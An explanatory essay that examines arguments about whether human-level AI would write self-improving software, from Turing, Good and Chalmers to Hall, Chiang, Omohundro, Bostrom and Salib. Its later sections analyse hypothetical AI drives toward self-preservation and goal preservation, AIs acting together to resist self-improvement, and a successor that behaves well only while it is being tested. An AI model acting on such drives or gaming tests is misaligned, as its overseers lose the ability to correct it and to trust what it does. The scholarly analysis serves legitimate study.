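# Would human-level AI write self-improving software? The argument and the analogy with human learning

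## What a mind or a program can change about itself

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is any change that a system makes to itself, or to its successor, that makes it better at its tasks. A successor is a new model that an existing model helps to design or train. Researchers have discussed self-improvement since the field began, largely because of the argument that a machine with general intelligence could do AI research as it does other work, and so could improve AI, including itself. A common objection is that people have general intelligence and learn all their lives, yet most do little to improve how they do routine work, let alone how they think.

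A human-level AI is a system that does cognitive work about as well as people do. Whether it could improve itself depends on its skill and on which parts of it are open to change. An AI that could improve itself might still not do so, just as many office workers could learn to touch-type but never do. Whether it would depends on aims, the effort and resources required, and who assigns the work.

"About as well as people do" is also vague. An AI that matches an ordinary clerk may be no better at designing AI than the clerk is. The invoice example further down assumes an AI that matches an ordinary competent worker, while some of the older arguments hold only if the AI matches an expert or a whole research community.

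### Turing, Dartmouth and Good

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought that writing an adult mind by hand would take too long. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers, working at his own pace of about a thousand digits of program a day, would need fifty years even if they threw nothing away. He proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. A teacher would instruct this "child machine" with rewards, punishments and plain language. The experimenter would see how well one child machine learned, alter its structure and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. Although a person would do the redesigning in this process, Turing wrote elsewhere in the paper that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its own programs to serve some purpose better.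 He expected this in the near future.

Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe completely how it will react. He answered that the full rules of operation stay the same, and that learning changes lesser, temporary rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change under it.

Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, they listed self-improvement as the fifth of seven aspects of the artificial intelligence problem. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement". This is a prediction about what such a machine would do, not only what it could do. It is also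 very easy to satisfy, because the proposal left open which activities counted, and even a student's revision for an exam would qualify.

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the version of the argument that people now quote most. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already imagined using a good enough machine to design a better one. His 1965 sentence, reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and counts designing machines among those activities. Good's machine is well above human level, so applying the argument to human-level AI needs separate justification.

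### How developers make a language model

How developers build a present AI system determines what it can change about itself. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the weights determine what the network does. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, to improve its later outputs.

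The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training a model. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model broad knowledge. In post-training, they train it further on selected examples or reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can verify, as in mathematics and code. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification.

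After that the weights mostly stay as they are. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call the resulting models "frozen-parameter models" (parameters are weights). Answering a user's question doesn't change the weights, so if the model solves a difficult problem, its weights keep no record of the solution. Developers do update models after release, often with more training, but the developers usually choose the data and the timing. Continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns from experience after its main training, is still a research problem.

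The scaffolding is an ordinary program around the model that gives it prompts, tools such as a web browser, a memory (often just files) and a working procedure. An AI agent is a model that uses scaffolding to pursue a goal over many steps. Scaffolding consists of text and code, so an agent with permission to edit files can edit its own scaffolding, whereas changing the model's weights takes a training run.

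*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) covers changes to an agent's model, its context (prompts and memory), its tools, and the architecture that connects these parts. The survey counts a change only if it comes from experience and has a lasting effect on how the agent acts. A model that gets a problem right by thinking longer about it has therefore not improved itself unless something carries over to the next problem.

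### Five levels of change

People and programs both change at several depths, and it helps to keep five of them apart.

| Level of change | Example in a person | Example in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Learning a new colleague's name | Saving a user's preferred date format in a memory file |
| Skills and habits | Learning to touch-type | Further training on programming exercises, after which the model solves more problems of that kind |
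| Tools and written procedures | Writing a checklist or building a spreadsheet | Writing a script, or editing the standing instructions in its scaffolding |
| Method of learning | Replacing rereading with self-testing before an exam | Changing the rule that selects which past attempts go into the next round of training |
| Underlying machinery | A change to the brain itself, such as a larger working memory | A new architecture, a new set of weights, or faster chips |

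Weights are a little hard to place in this table. They belong to the machinery because everything the model does depends on them, but they also store its knowledge and skills. Extra training on programming exercises changes the weights, as practice changes a person's brain, but may improve only the model's programming skill. The level therefore depends on what the change improves, not on where the system stores it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning robots, similarly argues that a change to weights, memory or code does not by itself show which kind of improvement has taken place.

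The machinery comes last here because people have the least access to it, and later rows are not simply better than earlier ones. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal without experiments, sorts the same material into six levels and puts the improving process at the top, above the weights.

The method of learning is the odd one out, and a little notation shows why. Gao and colleagues write the development of an agent as

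$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

where $\Pi_j$ is the whole agent when it meets task $j$, $\tau_j$ is the record of what it did on that task, $r_j$ is the feedback it got, and $f$ is the rule that turns this experience into a changed agent. New knowledge, skills and tools all change $\Pi$. A new method of learning changes $f$. An agent can go through thousands of versions of $\Pi$ under one unchanging $f$, which is more or less Turing's Constitution again.

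Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, is self-improvement in which each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. This requires a better $f$, whether the system revises $f$ directly or a gain elsewhere makes $f$ work better. A more capable agent can look like a better learner, so testing for this takes care. For a fair comparison, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* proposes giving the old and new improving procedures the same starting learner and memory, then measuring how much each improves the learner.

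Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses "self-modification" more narrowly, for programs that rewrite their code without getting any better, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Here the term covers any change a system makes to its own code, weights or training, whether or not the system gains by it. Yampolskiy also gives an example of self-improvement that runs out. Suppose a program that makes other programs faster is applied to its own code. The first pass might speed it up by 20 per cent and the second by 3. After a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, even though the program has improved the code that does the improving.

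In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that no deployed system has convincingly done so. But definitions differ, so people can agree on all the facts about an agent and still disagree about whether it improves itself recursively. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and later improvement. It does not require the later improvements to come any faster.

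### The same invoices, five ways

Suppose that a clerk and an AI agent each enter 1,000 supplier invoices a month into the same accounting program, and that each gets 50 of them wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

Five of the errors come from one supplier that prints the delivery date where everyone else prints the invoice date. Once the clerk and the agent know this, they each make 45 errors instead of 50. The gain is immediate, but the fact doesn't help with any other supplier. The clerk remembers it. The agent's weights have not changed, so it will repeat the mistake unless it writes the fact into a memory file and the scaffolding gives the model that file the next morning.

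With practice, the clerk learns to recognize the right cost code on sight. The agent gains an equivalent skill from a training run on corrected invoices. Errors fall to 30, this time across all suppliers, though neither gets better at drafting contracts. The company can copy the agent's new weights as often as it likes, but it can't copy the clerk's skill.

Next, the clerk and the model each write a small script that checks whether the lines on an invoice add up to the total. Errors fall to 10. Neither has become more capable, and the errors return if somebody deletes the script. But a colleague who never learned anything about invoices can use the script the same day. At this level the person and the program are close to equal, because both produce text that anyone can use.

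Then the clerk starts logging every mistake with its cause and reviewing the log on Fridays, and the agent changes how it draws lessons from failed entries. The error count stays at 10 that month, so anyone who measured only that month would see no improvement. But when the government introduces a new tax form, both adapt to it in two weeks instead of the six they would once have needed.

Finally, the developer puts a more capable model into the agent's scaffolding. Errors fall only from 10 to 8, but the agent now also writes better scripts, reads contracts more accurately and draws better lessons from its log. The clerk can do little comparable beyond drinking coffee and getting a good night's sleep. Because the developer made this change, it would count as self-improvement only if the agent had helped to design or train the new model.

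### Comparing like with like

Much of the disagreement over self-improving AI comes from comparing human change at one level with AI change at another. A sceptic may argue that an AI would not redesign its own architecture because clerks settle into a routine, but a routine is a matter of skills and habits. An enthusiast may describe an agent editing its standing instructions as a mind rewriting itself, when the human equivalent is an employee updating a checklist.

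In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) considers one argument against unlimited self-improvement and one for it, both drawn from human learning. The argument against is that people learn a great deal in childhood but then reach a stable understanding of the world, and show no runaway growth in ability. The argument for is that science has improved along a roughly exponential path. Hall finds the second argument more compelling, and concludes that self-improvement without a fixed limit probably requires a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. The two observations are compatible, because the first is about what a single mind learns in a lifetime, while science builds on knowledge, instruments and written methods that pass between minds over centuries.

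Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways human abilities have grown. Genetic evolution slowly changed the underlying design, cultural evolution accumulated textbooks, tools and techniques, and cooperation let people specialise. Einstein, they say, could not have derived general relativity if he had had to farm or hunt to survive. They credit culture and cooperation with most of the recent gains. They argue that AI systems differ from humans in having quick and fine-grained access to their own design, so design changes, which contributed least to recent human gains, could do much more for machines. They leave open how far this process would go.

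People and programs differ in what they can change about themselves, which limits what the analogy between them can prove in either direction. People have not rebuilt their brains, but they never had the means to try, so this is poor evidence about software that can edit its own code. The analogy is much closer for an agent with frozen weights, a memory file and some editable instructions, and there the ways people neglect their own methods are worth taking seriously.

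Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* uses AlphaGo Zero to make Good's idea plausible. This 2017 program played the board game Go against itself millions of times and gained in days the skill that would take a person a lifetime. Genewein and colleagues point out that its close relative AlphaZero learned this way with a fixed design. Such self-play is strong evidence that a machine can acquire skill far beyond what people reach, but much weaker evidence that it can improve its own way of learning, which people designed.

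The word "self" is also ambiguous. An AI that helps to train its successor counts as self-improving by the usual definition, although we would not ordinarily say that a clerk who trains her replacement has improved herself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and hardware can together form a self-improvement loop, so long as the gains of one round add to the capacity for the next. The fair human comparison for such a loop is a research laboratory rather than a single clerk.

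## Why general intelligence might include the skill of improving AI

Good's argument starts from a machine far above human level. For a human-level AI, the argument has four steps:

1. Designing AI is an intellectual task.
2. A machine with general intelligence can do the intellectual tasks that people can do.
3. So a machine with general intelligence can design AI.
4. So it can design a better version of itself.

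Step 1 is hard to dispute. AI researchers need chips and electricity, but the design work consists of reading papers, writing code and interpreting experiments. The argument is weaker at step 2, which doesn't specify who "people" are, and in the inference from step 3 to step 4.

Good assumed a machine that is a better designer than any person. Since people designed it, he could easily conclude that it could design a machine better than itself. Hall pointed out in 2007 that a machine that only equals its designers can do what they did, which was to build a machine as capable as themselves. It doesn't follow that either the people or the machine can go on improving without limit.

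Still, self-improvement may not stall when a machine only equals its designers. The designers would normally build something better a year or two later, and the machine could do that work as well as they could. Self-improvement would stall only if the best machine that people can build were exactly at human level.

### Which people set the human level?

Only a few people can design AI, and they need long training first, as heart surgeons do. Statements of the argument often skip over this. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, doesn't specify which humans it means when it describes the singularity (the usual name for a runaway rise in machine intelligence) as the idea that systems with a human level of intelligence could develop systems that surpass it.

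If the machine matches an average adult, step 3 fails, because most adults can't do AI research. This is partly because they lack training. With a few years of it, an average adult could probably prepare data, fix simple bugs and run experiments someone else designed, but would be much less likely to ever think of a better architecture.

If the machine matches a good AI researcher, step 3 holds. Step 4 is still too strong, since no single researcher builds a modern language model. Much like a new employee at an AI company, the machine would improve some part of the next system.

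If the machine matches a whole research community, step 4 follows almost immediately, because that community already produces better AI systems every year. But "human level" then describes an extraordinary machine, and building it becomes most of the difficulty.

A real system might not fit any of these descriptions. It might program better than nearly everyone but be very bad at planning a month's work. Its ability to improve itself depends on how good it is at AI research, which an average over all its abilities could hide.

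### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave Good's argument its most careful form. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
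2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for premise 1 and decades for each of the others. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a war, a shortage of resources or lack of interest, keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. The paper defines AI, AI+ and AI++, although a listener at one of Chalmers's talks complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that he refused to define them.

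In Chalmers's argument, an AI's human builders can make the first improvement, so the AI can start at the level of an average human even though average humans don't design AI. He argues that the builders will probably reach AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If they use machine learning, for example, they will probably soon find a better learning algorithm or train for longer. Some methods aren't extendible. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, a more accurate software copy of a brain wouldn't be more intelligent than the original.

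In Chalmers's argument, machines are certain to take over the design of AI only at AI+, which is by definition more intelligent than every person. That is Good's easy case, so the ambiguity of "human level" matters little to the argument. But the argument doesn't settle whether a human-level AI would improve itself, because people could do all the work of getting from AI to AI+, the step described in premise 2.

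Premise 3 rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Since many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, he also gives a version without it. Let $G$ be some measurable ability, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of $G$ that $x$ can build into another system. He needs two conditions. People must be able to build something better than themselves, so that $G'(\text{us}) > G(\text{us})$. And among the systems that follow, any increase in $G$ must bring at least a proportionate increase in $G'$. If the first machine is $\delta$ times as good as its makers, the $n$th machine can then reach

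$$G(\text{AI}_n) \ge \delta^n \, G(\text{us})$$

If $\delta = 1.1$, so that each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gain started at 10 per cent but halved with each generation, the total improvement would level off at about 21 per cent.

Chalmers suggests programming ability as one candidate for $G$. This makes the argument easier to apply to real systems, whose abilities are uneven, because a machine could meet the conditions while remaining mediocre at everything else. He adds that in principle the process could begin below human level, with a system that was unintelligent overall but good at improving itself, though he knows of no clear case.

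Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", which requires only that AIs be as good as human engineers. Suppose such AIs design computer chips, and chip speed doubles after every two years of their work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total time, $2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots$, never exceeds four years. Chalmers says physical limits would stop the speedup well before it became infinite. The calculation also leaves out the time that people and machines need to build a chip factory.

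### Where the objections land

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries and complained that only three of the seven outright sceptics had engaged with his premises in detail. The table sorts some of the objections from his two papers by the premise they challenge.

| Critic | Objection | Premise attacked |
|---|---|---|
| J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose | Human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do | Equivalence |
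| John Searle, Ned Block | A system could reproduce our behaviour and still have no mind | Equivalence |
| Arkady Plotnitsky | The brain, and the evolution that produced it, may be too complex to imitate | Equivalence |
| Igor Aleksander | Designing something more intelligent than ourselves would require complete self-knowledge | Extension |
| Drew McDermott | Each gain may be smaller than the last, so that the series approaches a limit | Amplification |

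Searle and Block's objection matters least here, because an unconscious machine that did good AI research would still produce better AI. Aleksander's is also weak. Evolution produced intelligence without self-knowledge, and Chalmers replies that machine learning may likewise reach it by a route quite unlike our own. Chalmers replies to McDermott that each new system in the argument is by definition better than the last by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal point, but not the more important question of whether each system could build such a successor.

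The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), objects that the argument "confuses intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve your intelligence" to do it. A superb chess player, for example, may not know how to make anyone better at chess, including herself. Walsh's target is a poor one, because he picks Chalmers's remark that "we" will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm, where the improvers are people. His objection has more force against premise 3, where machines improve machines. A defender of the argument can answer that AI research is itself a task, so a system that is good at all intellectual tasks is good at this one too. That answer works for Good's machine, which is good at everything by definition, but someone would have to show that a human-level AI is also good at AI research.

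Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may come close to human intelligence and concentrates on premise 3. Most of his case concerns how fast improvements become harder to find, but part of it concerns the skill of improving AI. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability is small, but it seems to make the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing intelligent systems. He also doubts that Turing's machines had any design ability, which they would need to produce the next generation. This seems right. Chalmers can restate the thesis in terms of programming ability instead of intelligence, but the Turing example would still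 not show that better programmers build proportionately better programmers.

### Hall and the "bootstrap fallacy"

In his paper, Hall asked whether there is any level of ability, which he called "universality", from which a mind could improve itself without limit. AI researchers had spent fifty years trying to build programs that would keep improving themselves, and every attempt had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Many had concluded that the idea was a mistake, the "bootstrap fallacy".

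Hall distinguishes universality from speed. He expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same program on hardware of the same price would think a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But it might still be unable to think anything that a person couldn't think with enough time.

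He presents three arguments against universality, beginning with animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. People seem to have limits too, since the rapid learning of childhood levels off. No known mind improves itself without limit, so anyone who believes in such a mind has to explain how it would work. The argument shows that an ability to learn isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence about human-level AI, because people, unlike chimpanzees, do build AI systems.

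The argument from experience draws on the history of AI research. Systems that learned from experience could learn only within an area their programmers had defined, while general systems gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them in. Even Eurisko, one of the two programs that came closest, eventually stopped making progress. The obvious way for a program to extend itself is to write more code, but research on automatic programming had largely stopped after the early 1980s. This part of the argument is less convincing now that language models routinely write code.

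Hall's remaining argument against universality concerns inductive bias, the assumptions that a learner brings to its evidence. A learner that expects every relationship to be a straight line needs only two points to find one, but it will never discover a curve. Stronger assumptions speed up learning but restrict what can be learned. They also make the learner more likely to settle on a local maximum, a position that every small change makes worse even though better ones exist further away. If Hall is right, any learner fast enough to be useful will have limits.

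Hall replies by citing an ideal method of prediction, described by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, that finds any regularity in any data. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever closer approximations. Hall also points to evolution, which searches and builds as the stalled programs did. If all such searches stalled, evolution should have stopped at single cells. It didn't, so Hall concludes that some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows.

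Hall puts more weight on human uniqueness. Chimpanzees share nearly all our genes, but there are only about 100,000 of them, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains 10 per cent larger than ours, yet by his account their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans arriving in Europe. He infers that our ancestors crossed some mental threshold, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would explain the difference. It would, but language and larger groups might too, since they let people keep and pass on what others had found, and one person alone in a forest would not get far beyond stone tools.

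Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing reply. A single person has a slow memory, a short life and often a fixed outlook. Science as a whole has none of these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn. The scientific community also answers the worry about inductive bias. Individuals often bring the wrong assumptions to a problem, but a community contains many different sets of assumptions, and eventually one fits. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, an outsider who proposed continental drift and turned out to be right. Hall then claims that anyone who can build a human-level machine can build one that emulates the scientific community, so human level is enough.

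Hall is more cautious about a single machine. He suggests that the average human mind may lie just below universality. He puts the IQ of a research scientist at about 140, notes that roughly 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers, and asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done" while one with an IQ of 140 would take off. The numbers are shaky, since only about one person in 260 reaches 140 on the usual scale, and Hall admits that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. But the distinction between doing more work and having new ideas doesn't depend on them.

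Hall expects any takeoff to be slower than others had feared, because he thinks unlimited self-improvement takes a whole community of AI scientists. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Programming has since become one of the things language models do best, so AI may reach the skills that matter for self-improvement earlier than he thought. His point about the community doesn't depend on which skills AI acquires first.

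### Chiang's programmer

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also considers the role of the community, but he draws a more sceptical conclusion in his March 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. *Until Its Time Comes*, a commentary that largely agrees with him, reports his view that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, not in individuals.

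The blog post *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter* quotes and disputes Chiang's best-known example. In it, an AI is exactly as capable as the average human programmer, and its owners make its computer a hundred times faster and let it run for a year. Chiang compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do but an assigned programming task.

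The prisoner could write a huge amount of code in that time. But a better AI may depend on an idea that an average programmer would never have, however long they had. Hall's sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 has the same limitation. This is an objection to step 3 if "human level" means the level of an average person, or even an average programmer, but it is much weaker if the machine matches a leading researcher.

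The blog post answers that Chiang treats the AI too much like a person. Nobody can attach a second brain to their own, but developers can give an AI more computing power, which the post calls the main "intelligence knob". However, Chiang already gives his programmer a hundred times the computing power, and uses all of it for speed. Developers can also use computing power to train a larger model, which may have ideas the old one would never have had. So the reply works only if the extra power goes into training rather than into making the same system think faster.

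Apart from any difference in time, civilisation has an advantage over the prisoner because it can draw on billions of people. Even if very few of them are capable of a breakthrough in AI, a large enough population will contain some, and universities and companies can look for them. On this view, innovation needs a large pool of talent, which a single human-level AI does not provide.

### Copies of one able researcher

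Suppose, for illustration, that one programmer in 5,000 could make the breakthrough. A country would need about 15,000 programmers to be 95 per cent sure of having at least one who could. A laboratory that wanted a hundred of them would have to search about half a million.

Developers need only one AI that is skilled at improving AI, because they can then run a hundred copies of it, or thousands if they have enough chips. Employers can't copy a skilled person. They have to find each new hire separately, and the best candidates are hired first.

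Copying Chiang's average programmer five thousand times wouldn't produce a brilliant one, though, whereas a group of five thousand different programmers would probably include one. Developers still have to produce the first able system, and a full-scale training run costs too much to repeat thousands of times. But they can train a model for programming and research, test it and train it again rather than rely on chance, so the rarity of brilliant programmers among people may be a poor guide to how hard it is to produce such a system.

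More copies might also do research that makes AI cheaper to run, which would allow still more copies. Chalmers finds this idea, a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, in a 1985 article by Solomonoff. Genewein and colleagues describe the same loop and add that nobody knows at what point frictions will begin to slow it.

How much a thousand copies are worth depends partly on how alike they are. A discussion under *rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns on this question. The post introduces a paper that its author wrote with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, in defence of the singularity hypothesis. By default, the two assume that the number of AI researchers grows in direct proportion to effective compute, which is roughly computing power adjusted for better algorithms. In symbols,

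$$N \propto C^{\gamma}$$

where $N$ is the number of researchers, $C$ is effective compute and $\gamma$ is 1. A thousand times the compute then gives a thousand times the researchers. If similar copies added less and less, one could represent this with a lower $\gamma$. At 0.5, for example, the same compute would be worth only about 32 times as many.

A commenter objected that two researchers bring different ideas and backgrounds, while two copies of an AI are identical. The author replied by imagining Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory. Copies of Ava would start out with the same ideas, but they could retrain and have new ones, as engineers do. If a company hired ordinary engineers instead, each new recruit would be worse, on average, than Ava. The commenter accepted this for a few copies, but said a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", with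 her blind spots built into everything it did.

Both were reasoning from a thought experiment, and which of them is right probably depends on the work. If a laboratory has a thousand separate bugs to fix, a thousand Avas can take one each, and it hardly matters that they think alike. It matters more when the work needs a breakthrough. If each of a thousand independent researchers has a 1 per cent chance of finding the right idea, somebody will almost certainly find it, but if a thousand copies think in exactly the same way, the chance that any of them finds it is still 1 per cent.

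Real copies would fall somewhere in between. A language model's output involves some randomness, and copies that work on different problems will build up different notes and memories. But they share the assumptions in their weights, and in Hall's account, a variety of assumptions kept science from getting stuck. A thousand copies of one of Wegener's opponents might have rejected continental drift indefinitely. Developers could get more variety by training several models on different material, although each would need its own training run.

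## Whether such a system would want to change itself

A system that could do AI research well enough to improve itself might still choose not to. Chalmers listed this lack of interest among the things that could defeat his argument. The question arises for systems about as good as a professional AI researcher, or better, because a system must be able to find an improvement before it can decide whether to make it.

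Here, saying that a machine "wants" or "fears" something means only that it chooses its actions as if it did. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of tax returns. People fill them in to stay out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An AI could likewise improve itself without any urge to be better, because the improvement helped with something else.

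### Why almost any goal might be enough

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that nearly all AIs would tend to improve themselves, whatever their designers built them to do. A system takes the actions that it expects to serve its goal, and one option is to change its own software or hardware. Omohundro points out that most actions help once, but a good change of this kind helps with everything the system does afterwards. The system therefore has a strong reason to look for such changes.

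His usual example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement, the robot would want to improve its search algorithms, the part of the program that looks through possible moves. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it wins 60 of the 100 games it plays each month, and that it could raise this to 70 by taking a month off to improve its search. It would give up 60 wins that month and then gain 10 a month, so it would break even after six months of play. If the owner plans to scrap the robot in three months, it will win more games by leaving its search alone.

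The argument therefore assumes a lasting goal, an ability to plan, and a gain large enough to justify the time and resources spent. The robot must also know that it could change its search algorithm. Many current AI agents don't meet these conditions. If somebody asks an agent to enter today's invoices, its goal lasts only an afternoon, so it has no reason to spend a month improving itself.

It isn't even clear that a language model has a goal in the required sense. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk about his paper, Omohundro (2009) expected systems to become more consistent as they improved, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. A system that could inspect itself would have a reason to remove such loops. In the limit, it would act as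 if it were maximising a single score for how good each outcome is, which economists call a utility function. Bostrom argues that an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit its inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of fixing them. The same seems to apply to inconsistent preferences.

Bostrom generalized Omohundro's idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, acquiring resources, and improving one's own reasoning. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions, so it is more likely to achieve its final goals.

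Bostrom was writing mainly about machines far above human level, and he attached conditions that people who cite the thesis tend to omit. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. If intelligence takes time, effort or storage, an agent may prefer to have less of it. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom is most confident that the thesis holds for an agent with more or less unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. A human-level AI that does bookkeeping, and whose developers upgrade it every few months, is very different from such an agent.

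The phrase "almost any goal" is also imprecise. A system whose only goal is to be switched off as soon as possible has no use for more ability. Still, a simple count supports Omohundro and Bostrom. Suppose a system can bring about 10 outcomes as it is and another 90 after improving itself. If each of the 100 is equally likely to be the one it most prefers, then 90 per cent of possible goals favour improvement, assuming improvement has no drawbacks. But an AI's goals come from training that developers choose, not from a random draw, and that training might reliably produce systems that finish the job in front of them and stop. The answer depends on which goals real training produces, and counting possible goals can't establish that.

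### The risk of becoming something else

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro warns that a faulty self-modification might stop a system from working, or might garble its internal description of its goals so that it later acts against what it now wants. Either would be a disaster by the system's current goals. In his talk, he gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist's suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. He therefore expected systems to study themselves closely before they changed anything.

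Bostrom observes that people, by contrast, often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake once it is born.

In the talk, Omohundro still thought self-improvement would happen. He called it "in some sense a force of nature" and mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. That figure shows that people will pay for advice on improving themselves, but they often don't use better methods.

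In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that a cautious AI would usually decline to improve itself. He defends three claims: an AI that can improve itself has reason to fear the improved system, such AIs would probably recognise the danger, and they could act together to resist self-improvement.

His first claim reuses the standard argument that advanced AI may threaten people. Alignment, the task of making a system pursue the goals its maker intends, is difficult, and a very capable system with the wrong goals is dangerous to anyone in its way. The argument applies whether the maker is a human or an AI.

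Salib considers an AI that makes paper clips. Suppose it builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new system may dismantle the hardware that its maker runs on. Giving the successor the same goal may not help. If each AI's goal covers only the paper clips that it makes itself, the two compete for materials, and the successor is better at getting them.

The AI might instead retrain itself on the same reward used to train it originally. Salib's objection to this is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward during training. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, but those ancestors came to care about food and sex. Similarly, training that rewards making paper clips might produce an AI that cares about bending metal. With more training on the same reward, the AI might discover that casting is more efficient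 and come to care about casting instead. The retrained AI would make more paper clips, but the retraining would have failed by the standards of the old AI, which cared about bending metal.

Salib also cites an experiment with a program that opened locked chests in a virtual world, using up a key for each. Its reward came only from opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. Researchers then put the program in a world with twice as many keys as chests, and it still collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

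### Why a smarter successor is hard to trust

The AI could first try to check its successor's goals, most directly by reading them from the successor's weights, but nobody knows how to do this. As Salib explains, learned goals are spread across billions of weights. The AI would have the same difficulty reading its own goals, so it may not know exactly what it is trying to preserve.

Testing is easier but less conclusive. The chest-opening program would have passed every test in which chests outnumbered keys. A test can only rule out goals that would make a program behave differently in that test, and a capable successor might recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

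The AI also can't predict everything its successor will do. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves, because if she could, she could play just as well. She can confidently predict that the grandmaster will try to win, and similar knowledge about a successor would be enough. But she can predict this because she already knows what grandmasters want, while the AI is still trying to find out what its successor would want.

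To prove that a successor would keep its values, an AI would need an exact definition of "still cares about what I care about" that applies to a neural network, and nobody has one. A programmer can prove that a short sorting program always puts a list in order because "in order" has an exact definition. Even with a definition, logic would limit what the AI could prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI that accepted only what it could prove by the rules of such a system could not prove that a successor using the same rules, or stronger ones, would never derive a falsehood. These obstacles to proof probably matter less in practice than the problems with reading and testing, since people rarely demand proof before they act and an AI needn't either.

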